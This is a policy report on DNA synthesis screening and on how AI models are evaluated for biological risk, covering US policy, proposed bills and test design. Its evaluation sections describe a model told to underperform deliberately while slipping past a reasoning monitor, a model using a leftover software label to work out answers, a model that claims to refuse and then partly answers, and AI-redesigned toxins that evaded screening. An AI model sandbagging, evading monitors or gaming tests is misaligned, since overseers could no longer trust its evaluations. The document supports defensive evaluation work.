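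Screening by function requires a database of harmful sequences, which would be useful to an attacker. HHS therefore recommends encrypting the database, restricting access to it and vetting the staff who handle it. List-based screening carries less of this risk because governments already publish the names of regulated organisms.

A standard can also prescribe a method or set a performance target. The 2010 guidance prescribed a method called Best Match, in which software identifies the known sequence most similar to each part of an order. All suppliers can apply it in the same way, and small companies do not have to evaluate alternatives. However, a fixed method gives developers little reason to invent a better one. In 2023 HHS allowed any approach that a supplier judged to be at least as good. A performance target, such as catching a given share of sequences in an independent test, would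 allow new methods without relying on the supplier's judgment, but its value would depend on the quality of the test. Some respondents to HHS's 2020 consultation asked for performance standards of this kind.

### Building a shared test

In November 2022, developers still had no shared materials or methods for testing their tools, according to *Workshop Report* (Beal, Carter and colleagues, 2022). An IGSC working group built a prototype in 2023. Four developers ran their tools on genetic sequences from a group of livestock viruses, a bacterium and a fungus, and the working group compared the results.

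The tools agreed almost completely on the viruses, where 99.87% of the sequences ended up flagged. They gave consistent answers for 88.9% of the bacterial sequences and 98.4% of the fungal ones, but those figures overstate how well the tools performed. More than a third of the consistent answers for the bacterium, and nearly five-sixths of those for the fungus, were for sequences that no tool could confidently flag or clear. The tools agreed on these mainly because biologists do not know what the genes do. Many of the disputed bacterial sequences were ordinary genes that the group considered low-risk but that the law might still cover. Better software cannot resolve that legal question, so Wheeler and colleagues planned to ask the US Commerce Department for rulings.

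The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, then built a test set based on HHS's recommendations and sent it, without the answers, to developers of screening tools. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* that every tool exceeded 95% sensitivity (the share of sequences of concern that it caught) and 97% accuracy (the share of all sequences that it classified correctly). When the tools disagreed about a sequence, usually only one differed from the rest. These results are good evidence that the leading tools meet a common minimum, but they don't show whether a supplier's whole procedure works, because a company with excellent software can still approve the wrong customer.

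President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told NIST to develop specifications and ways of assessing compliance, and told the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests for screening systems. Epstein and colleagues report that neither agency had produced these when the Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025.

NIST made its test set public, so any developer can use it and outsiders can compare the results. But developers can also tune their tools to the test. Gemler and colleagues, for example, set some of UltraQUICK's thresholds by experimenting with the NIST data and then validated the tool on the same data, so its error rates on unfamiliar sequences may be higher.

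A confidential test prevents this kind of tuning and hides its sequences from attackers, but suppliers have to trust whoever keeps it, and outside scientists cannot check whether its answers are right. Wheeler and colleagues distinguish a broad test set, which helps developers find weaknesses, from the narrower one that a certifying body would use to pass or fail a tool. Public data suits the broad set, but a certifier would do better to keep its questions hidden and change them regularly. No such certifier existed when Wheeler and colleagues wrote.

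### How Microsoft and the screening developers fixed a shared weakness

A study led by Microsoft researchers found a weakness in DNA screening that tests on natural sequences would miss. The student newspaper The Tech (2025) reports that in 2023 Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann worked with the protein designer David Baker to create altered versions of the toxin ricin with AI. They sent the sequences to four DNA suppliers, and virtually all the sequences passed screening.

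This happened because the software relied on resemblance, and AI design tools can propose a protein whose sequence differs from the natural one but which may still do the same thing. HHS had foreseen the problem. In its October 2023 guidance, issued the same month as the workshop, it mentioned harmful proteins with completely new sequences and encouraged suppliers to develop software that could predict what such proteins do.

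Before publishing, the researchers showed their paper at the workshop to Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, who advised them against distributing it. They then carried out a larger study with screening developers and suppliers. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI software to redesign proteins of concern and tested whether the screening tools detected the new variants. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that there were more than 75,000 variants. The tools did not catch them reliably. After developers updated the tools, the team repeated the test, and the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, as GlobalSpec reported.

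The 97% figure applies only to those of the 75,000 variants that the team considered most likely to work like the natural protein. It cannot be compared directly with the near-total failure in the early ricin trial, which used different sequences. More importantly, the designs were computer predictions, and as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out, the researchers did not show that any of them would be dangerous. The study proved that the software had a gap, but it could not show how many working toxins would have passed through it or whether an attacker could have made one.

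Developers shipped the fixes before *Science* published the study in October 2025. Many of the participants already knew one another, which probably helped. Seven of the nine people who wrote the IGSC working group's paper on its prototype test were also among the twelve who wrote the *Science* study. They included staff from screening developers and from two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. These people could find the fault, change the software and get the new version into use without waiting for a regulator. But some of the people who measured the improvement had a stake in the tools, so the 97% figure is not third-party verification.

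The team published its main findings but placed the sensitive data under managed access through IBBIS. Developers can apply for the altered sequences to test new tools, but the public cannot download these designs, which once passed screening. The restriction also means that outside scientists cannot freely repeat the work. The arrangement depends on IBBIS having enough expertise and money to judge requests for as long as the data remains sensitive.

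The updates deal with altered versions of proteins already known to be harmful. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one scientist said that predicting which newly created proteins might be dangerous would be a significant challenge. For such proteins, screening may need help from other safeguards, such as proposed watermarks that would identify a protein as AI-designed. The updates also protect only suppliers that use them.

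## Making DNA screening binding on suppliers and customers

Better screening software makes no difference at a supplier that does not screen, and for about two decades screening was voluntary for US suppliers. The US government now uses its research money to make screening compulsory for part of the market. Congress and California have also considered laws that would bind suppliers directly.

### The 2024 framework and its long replacement

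The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) made screening a condition of federal funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published it on 29 April 2024, as President Biden's executive order on AI had instructed. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, researchers with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from companies that followed the framework. Suppliers could still choose not to follow it, but they would lose those sales.

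Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025) summarises the requirements for suppliers. They had to check every 200-nucleotide window of an order for sequences of concern, with further changes due on 13 October 2026. They could use any commercial, open-source or in-house software, but were to assess it against NIST standards where NIST had published them. They could exempt sequences that met the definition of concern but posed no known risk.

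The condition covered purchases made with federal life sciences funding, according to *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, a guide from the same centre. A laboratory with both federal and private grants could therefore use the private grant to buy from a supplier that did not screen. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed covering entire organisations, and all federal research funding related to synthesis, so that more suppliers would have a commercial reason to screen.

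Parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told OSTP to revise or replace it. The White House missed the August 2025 deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, it was unclear how much of the old framework still applied. HHS kept it online with a note that agencies would revise or replace it, whereas ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, published in September 2026, described it as already scrapped.

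The old timetable still applied. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned on 2 October that suppliers had eleven days before the framework's test changed from resemblance to function. The government had promised guidance on applying the new test but had not issued it. Suppliers were therefore preparing for the framework's hardest technical change without instructions, while expecting the government to replace the whole document. The government replaced it 23 days after the change fell due.

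ARI had warned in July 2025 that this kind of reversal between administrations could weaken the market incentive to screen. It recommended that Congress write into law both the funding requirement and a process for updating the technical guidance without new legislation.

### What the November 2026 policy requires

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the policy's main clauses. The policy still relies on research funding but adds outside checks and heavier penalties.

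| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Researchers spending federal life sciences money | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding |
| How a supplier qualifies | Mostly by declaring that it complies | By certification as an "Adherent Supplier" |
| Length of sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, with changes due in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides or more |
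| Screening tool | The supplier's choice | One that NIST has verified |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | Rules on their sale and on each job they run |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Both screeners and suppliers must report |

Much of this, including the 50-nucleotide minimum, comes from the voluntary HHS and IGSC rules. Certified suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.

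The greater change is that NIST will test suppliers, which largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework. It will red-team both the suppliers and the screening tools, which means testing them as an adversary would. Tests on suppliers could reveal failures that software tests miss, such as a salesperson who accepts a false identity. NIST will also write the standards for screening and verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them.

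NSTM-6 requires benchtop machines to have a built-in check that blocks any job a verified screener has not authorised. A laboratory may use a machine offline only in limited circumstances that meet conditions verified by NIST.

The policy also has verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve. NIST will set common timelines and procedures. Most flagged orders are harmless, so those procedures will have to keep thousands of reports about ordinary research from reaching the FBI, or investigators may overlook the few that matter.

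The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. NSTM-6 ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university that took federal money while falsely claiming to follow the policy could face a fraud case. The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, so an employee who knows of a false claim has a financial reason to expose it. Separately, a violator can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

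One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives a university's purchasing office a strong reason to block uncertified suppliers for everyone, which is probably more reliable than asking each scientist to check. But it also gives the university a reason to keep quiet about mistakes. Officials may also hesitate to cut off a large research university because one laboratory bought from the wrong company, so they will need a milder response for minor or accidental breaches.

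NSTM-6 takes effect in phases and reaches full force in October 2027. Until then, much depends on NIST, because suppliers need verified tools before they can be certified, and laboratories need certified suppliers to buy from.

### What the policy leaves out

Biosecurity experts gave *Science* mixed views of the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy as a start that would make DNA harder to misuse.

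Esvelt thinks some key wording is still vague, and he objects to the 50-nucleotide minimum because it exempts shorter pieces, which a customer could order from several suppliers. Lowering the minimum would cause many more false alarms. Suppliers could instead compare orders with each other, but they would need a way to do so without revealing customers' designs to competitors. Esvelt also expects the policy to greatly increase the workload of biosafety officers at universities and institutes.

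Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines. Many machines are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. The strongest control on benchtop synthesis will therefore spread only as fast as laboratories replace their equipment. Gronvall also worries that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and that the policy applies only in the United States. She regards screening as necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic.

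Esvelt and NTI both identify a large gap in NSTM-6, which does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Its text calls for agencies to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing this. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will extend the checks to every customer. A supplier with many federally funded customers may do so, since one procedure for all orders is simpler than two. A supplier with only private customers has no federal business to lose and would bear the whole cost of screening.

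The policy may also be as fragile as the one it replaced. A future administration can revise it, and the policy itself calls for a review at least every four years.

### Why suppliers ask for regulation

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally requires a company to turn a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the order. He concludes that if companies have to choose between certain revenue and voluntary guidance, one of them will eventually choose the revenue. The preamble to NSTM-6 also notes that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip safeguards.

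A law would remove that disadvantage by imposing the cost on every supplier. It would also protect the whole industry's reputation, since a disaster traced to one careless company would damage the others too. But established suppliers have another reason to favor a mandate: it would cost them less than new entrants, because they already own the software and employ the reviewers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, cites industry support as one reason for the issue's political momentum and regulatory capture as one of the risks. Legislators should therefore trust suppliers more when they say voluntary rules are failing than when they advise on how costly or detailed the new rules should be.

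GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and national security specialists from both parties, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories considered screening one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures available. They asked Congress to act during its current session and to set one national standard.

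The letter emphasizes records, which can serve purposes that a screening tool cannot. Its signatories argued that records would help when no single sequence looked worrying by itself, and that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know their orders can be traced. The first benefit depends on someone being able to search different suppliers' records. Deterrence would probably have little effect on an attacker who expected to be caught or did not care.

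Signing was an easy decision for AI companies because, as ChinaTalk notes, the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers and very little on AI developers. The AI companies' signatures don't show whether they would accept a comparable law for their own models. The DNA manufacturers' support is more significant, since they would have to submit to the inspections.

### Three bills that would bind suppliers

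The most detailed federal proposal is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3741). Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 29 January 2026 (National Law Review), with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar as his partner (ChinaTalk). According to CongressDocket's section-by-section summary, the bill would bind anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA for customers in the United States, or who makes, distributes or resells synthesis machines for them, however those customers are funded. Foreign companies that sell to American customers would also be covered.

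S. 3741 would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write the regulations, with NIST's help. Suppliers would have to screen all orders and check that customers were who they claimed to be and had a legitimate purpose. They would also undergo audits and random red-team tests, and a supplier that failed could lose its approved status after a grace period. The regulations would include a way to detect orders split between suppliers without exposing customers' private information, which addresses one of Esvelt's objections to NSTM-6.

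To limit the burden on research, the bill also calls for faster reviews for legitimate institutions, exemptions for harmless sequences and expert help for suppliers with ambiguous orders. Officials could provisionally add a newly discovered danger to the list without waiting for the full consultation, and would have to review the regulations at least every two years. Customer information submitted under the rules would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Attorney General could bring a civil case against a company that broke the rules, and BillTrack50 (2026) describes the possible penalties as significant.

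The second federal bill, H.R. 10197, aims to improve the security of synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". According to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), it has support from both parties and the House received it on 31 August 2026. The bill appears to be the one that ChinaTalk attributes to Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan and describes as narrower than the Senate's.

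California's bill, AB 1864, would make following the federal framework a condition of access to the state's market. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) explains that a manufacturer could not make benchtop machines in California, or sell or deliver them to customers there, unless it followed the framework as revised in September 2024. California Assembly Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) describes a matching ban for companies that sell DNA or RNA. As introduced, the bill also allowed the state's Department of Public Health to write its own regulations.

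| | S. 3741 | AB 1864 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Suppliers, machine makers and resellers selling to people in the United States | DNA suppliers and machine makers that produce or sell in California |
| Who writes the rules | The Secretary of Commerce, with NIST | The state legislature, which adopts a federal text |
| How the rules change | Review at least every two years | The legislature amends the bill's definition |
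| Consequence of a violation | Civil enforcement by the Attorney General and loss of approved status | No lawful production, sale or delivery in California |

The California Legislature's *AB 1864* makes the September 2024 text the only valid version of the framework, whatever federal agencies do later. This would protect California if a president weakened the standard. But the White House has now replaced that text, so a supplier in the state could meet the new federal policy, NSTM-6, and still have to show separately that it met the older rules. Gammack praises California for acting but argues that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to administer and easy to get around.

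None of these bills had clearly become law by mid-November 2026. The last action BillTrack50 lists for the Senate bill is its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Cotton introduced it, and Policy Soup lists H.R. 10197 as being with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. AB 1864 had passed the Assembly and reached the Senate Judiciary Committee by June, and the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) still listed it as a bill on 3 October. A separate measure to support screening standards at NIST, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (2026), was listed for a House vote in the week of 20 July.

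Federal bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI now hopes the next Congress will pass the legislation. It wants the sponsors to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 into one bill that covers every supplier, reseller and machine maker, including those that sell to foreign customers. The merged bill would require Commerce to issue binding rules within a year and NIST to test screening tools against both natural and AI-designed sequences. NTI reports that major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the entire US market.

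### How gaps in coverage weaken the whole system

To see why the uncovered part of the market matters so much, suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and that each catches 90% of dangerous orders. These figures are assumed, but they resemble the 2030 targets that *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

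If a malicious buyer chooses a supplier at random, the chance of being stopped is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the order goes through 28% of the time. But a buyer who is refused can try again. The chance that three independent attempts all fail is 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. A buyer who knows of a supplier that does not screen always succeeds.

The next table shows what happens if the system perfects either its software or its coverage and leaves the other unchanged.

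| Suppliers that screen | Dangerous orders each one catches | One random attempt succeeds | At least one of three succeeds | One attempt by a buyer who knows the weakest supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 28% | 63% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 49% | 100% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 27% | 10% |

Perfect software barely helps in this example because the buyer can still go to a supplier that does not use it. Having every supplier screen helps much more, even with imperfect software, and is the only change that affects the well-informed buyer. This is the main argument for a law that covers every supplier. For the same reason, a high share of orders screened can be misleading, because the large suppliers may handle nearly all the DNA that scientists buy, but an attacker needs only one small company that does not check.

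Treating attempts as independent overstates the attacker's chances if many suppliers use the same software or database, because a sequence that one of them catches will then fail at the others too. If all the screening suppliers caught exactly the same 90% of dangerous sequences, three random attempts would succeed about 54% of the time instead of 63%. But a sequence missed by one supplier would then get past them all, as happened with the AI-altered proteins in the Microsoft study.

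When screening doesn't cover every supplier, it helps if buyers cannot tell which suppliers are lax. Monrad and colleagues set a target that policies and public disclosures should keep a malicious buyer uncertain about where an order might get through. Certification makes that difficult because federally funded laboratories have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone who can see that list can also work out who is missing from it. A missing supplier may still screen voluntarily, so the list is an imperfect guide for an attacker, but a partial mandate gives an attacker more information than a universal mandate or no mandate would.

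Reports of refused orders can prevent the second and third attempts. In the original example, if every refusal led the authorities or other suppliers to stop the buyer before the next order, the chance of success would stay at 28%. If reports stopped the buyer only half the time, it would be about 42% over three attempts. A report that an official reads a month later might do nothing, since suppliers can deliver short pieces of DNA within a day. NIST's reporting timelines under NSTM-6 are therefore as important as the duty to report. The policy will also work better if a warning can reach other suppliers as well as the FBI.

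Not all refused customers are malicious, and a student with incomplete paperwork may reasonably try another company. A report of a refused order should therefore prompt a closer look at the customer's next order, not an automatic ban. Reporting also does not catch a buyer who goes straight to a supplier that does not screen, because that supplier has no refusal to report.

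## Testing general-purpose AI models for biological risk

NIST can test a DNA screening tool against sequences it has already classified, but nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for testing a general-purpose AI model. A model may explain a method, correct a mistake or operate design software, and how much this helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skills and on what else the attack requires. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that testing the risk from end to end is very hard, so testers rely on "snapshots" of what a model can do.

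Companies, governments and non-profits work together to test AI models for biological risk, largely under voluntary agreements. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are stepping up this testing, partly because the hacking abilities of recent models caused alarm in 2026.

### How a joint test is arranged

The company and the tester first agree on which version of the model the tester will see, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. They then choose threat scenarios, which describe the attacker, the attacker's goal and where the attacker would probably get stuck. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI uses three detailed scenarios for its lower danger threshold, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It keeps them secret but has shown them to selected outsiders for comment. It is developing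 four more for its higher threshold and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to help define them.

The scenarios determine which abilities are worth measuring. Testers write or choose questions and give them to both the model and human experts for comparison. They also set the model longer tasks on a computer, and specialists question it freely. If testers have enough time and money, they can run a human uplift trial, like the one with novices in a laboratory. Separate tests check whether the safeguards block dangerous requests and allow harmless ones.

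The outside testers then report their findings, and the company considers them alongside its own. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

| Party | What it brings | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | The model, versions without safeguards, records of real use and computing power | It judges a product that its employer wants to sell |
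| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government scientists and a route to classified knowledge | It may be unable to publish what it learns |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | A government technical team that tests models before release | It depends on companies for timely access |
| SecureBio | Practising biologists, private question sets and expert scores | It needs an invitation to test an unreleased model |
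| RAND | Analysis of the whole path to an attack, and tests of openly released models | Its tests cover only parts of that path |

CAISI is part of NIST, where Guerra worked before she joined RAND. She recounts in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) how she built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks while at NIST. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements that gave CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release.

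Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has a different job from AISI. Its first projects aim to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, according to the government announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

Government results on biology can be hard to find in public documents. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, includes a contribution from AISI, but that contribution covers whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. AISI could not complete part of that work and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The card's outside assessment of biological capabilities comes from SecureBio, so readers cannot tell whether government biologists would agree with it.

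### What question sets can show

Question sets are cheap to run and easy to repeat, so testers can compare one model with the next. OpenAI used four of them to judge whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat. Its main concern was practical laboratory knowledge, which it considers one of the main obstacles for a novice. For each set, it chose a warning score based on how well experts had done. In three sets, that score is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. In the fourth, which tests hands-on knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would receive.

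| Subject of the questions | Number of questions | Warning score | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds two of the four warning scores if refusals count as wrong answers, and three if they count as right answers. OpenAI counts them as right because a model may refuse questions it could have answered correctly. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation. In the hands-on set, the two scores imply that Astra got 38 questions right and refused 16, so leaving out the refusals gives 38 out of 44. Astra's score on this set is therefore 63% if refusals count as wrong, 86% if they are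 left out and 90% if they count as right. All three methods are defensible, but only the first puts Astra below the warning score, so the parties should agree on a method before anyone sees the results.

RAND points out that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, so a high score does not mean that the model can cause an outbreak. A user also does not become an expert by using a model that beats experts on a test. The comparison with experts can itself be weak, because SecureBio often gives each specialist only some of the questions. Only one expert outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a test of very rare biological knowledge, and that person had answered just two questions.

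A low score does not prove that a model is safe. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better prompts, further training or more time might bring out abilities that the testers missed. A model could also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do so on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The experiment shows that testers could miss deliberate underperformance, although it does not show that Astra hides its abilities on its own initiative.

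Question sets also become less useful over time. Once leading models get most of the answerable questions right, a set can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four sets for this reason. Questions can also leak into training data, which raises scores without improving the underlying ability. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and regularly compares scores on those with scores on the rest. It also bars companies from training on its tests and gives them only overall scores, so they cannot tune a model to particular questions.

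### Tests that come closer to real work

Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe a shift in 2025 from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands people's ability to cause harm. SecureBio now gives AI agents tasks that require planning, writing code and using biological software. These tests can reveal abilities that written answers do not, but they do not include laboratory work.

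SecureBio's results for Astra, as summarised by OpenAI, show why testers need to assess both knowledge and practical computer tasks. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. But it did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on rare specialist knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%). The gains were clearer in practical computer tasks. A version of Astra without safeguards was asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and its versions reached 83% of the original models' performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks.

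Those figures are comparable only because the tasks were the same. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave Sol an average of 82% on this benchmark, and comparing that number with Astra's 83% would suggest that the new model had barely improved.

SecureBio also tests whether a model can get a dangerous order past DNA screening. The version of Astra without safeguards scored 0.728, and the equivalent version of Sol scored 0.726. Astra also gave the first answer to receive full marks on both of SecureBio's criteria, though SecureBio's experts doubted the answer's efficiency and reliability and left open whether it would work in practice. The ordinary launch version of Sol refused the task. Such results matter to DNA suppliers as well as AI companies, because a supplier can fix a weakness in its screening even if the AI company cannot remove the ability from its model.

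Specialists who question a model directly can find problems that automatic scoring misses. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. They found that it sometimes said it was refusing and then gave part of the answer. A scoring program that checked only for the refusal would have marked such a reply as safe. But the findings depend on the specialists' interests and judgement, so another three scientists might have asked different questions.

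Uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model adds to what people can do, and OpenAI says further laboratory trials could change its conclusion about Astra. But trials are slow, and testers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. The novice laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and companies had released several generations of models by the time its results could inform a decision. A company that releases a new model every few months cannot wait for a trial of each one, so trials are more useful for checking whether faster tests predict that effect.

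### Testing the safeguards

A capable model may still be safe to offer to the public if its safeguards work. As with DNA screening, testers have to measure both how often the safeguards miss dangerous requests and how often they block legitimate ones, because a model that refused every question about viruses would be of little use to doctors and vaccine developers.

SecureBio tests models on one set of requests that it thinks they should refuse and another that it thinks they should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the first set, up from 66.2% for Sol. It answered 95.3% of the second, down from 99% for Sol, which means it wrongly refused about four more requests per hundred. SecureBio had noted in its report on Sol that the best-performing models refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests.

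OpenAI's own test had much better results, with safe responses to 99.8% of the most severe biological requests and 97% of those that could serve good or bad purposes. The two organisations used different requests and different definitions of a safe answer, so neither result disproves the other. But anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have thought the safeguards were nearly perfect.

Scores from different testers are even harder to compare. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested xAI's Grok 4.6 on 46 tasks that hid a hazard inside what looked like ordinary research. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok was the best model tested at refusing these tasks while still completing routine ones, but it refused only 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. This does not show that Grok is less safe than Astra, because LatchBio's disguised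 tasks are a different test from SecureBio's.

Testers also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. OpenAI built a set of attacks that had worked against earlier models, and Astra resisted 98.2% of the most severe biological ones, compared with 10.3% for Sol. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, since OpenAI chose attacks that its older models were likely to fail. OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacking program it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar ones. Four private firms also searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. This result covers only the methods they tried in the time they had, and OpenAI considers it likely that some widely usable jailbreaks exist for any model of this type.

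Most of these tests rely on the company controlling the model. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found them comparable in ability to the leading closed models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. A refusal score is therefore a poor measure of the risk from an open-weight model. Developers should assume that some users will have a version without safeguards, and decide whether to publish the model based on what that version can do.

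### Why a danger threshold is a judgement

Companies use thresholds to turn test results into decisions. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers models that can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. Its "Critical" threshold covers models that can help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Anthropic has a similar pair, called CB-1 for known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

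OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical. It assessed the Critical threshold with four tests of biological prediction, three of them based on unpublished experimental data, and Astra scored below the warning level in all four. In one, Astra scored 0.528, nearly the same as Sol's 0.529, against a warning level of 0.600. In another, on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 against a warning level of 0.60.

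Those warning scores are partly guesses. OpenAI describes several of them as difficult to set and chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If it had set the first score at 0.5, both Astra and Sol would have exceeded it without either model being any more dangerous. The tests also measure the real danger only indirectly. OpenAI deliberately chose harmless biology for them, so it has to assume that a model good at these predictions would also be good at more dangerous ones.

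Testers also need to check that the tests themselves work. OpenAI has retired one of its earlier measures for the Critical threshold, partly because some versions of the model used a label left in the software to work out how many correct answers each problem had. Testers would not have noticed this from the scores alone.

Companies also have to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. NTI praised OpenAI for a similar decision to rate ChatGPT Agent High without definitive evidence of the risk. This precaution is reasonable because unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some researchers, whereas a missed danger could kill many people. But it means a High rating does not prove that a model has helped, or could help,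 a novice build a weapon.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as above its CB-1 threshold but below CB-2, and it deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections. Deciding whether a model crosses CB-2 has become harder. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model had reached the top of many of the concrete tests, which left more to the company's judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for its previous models.

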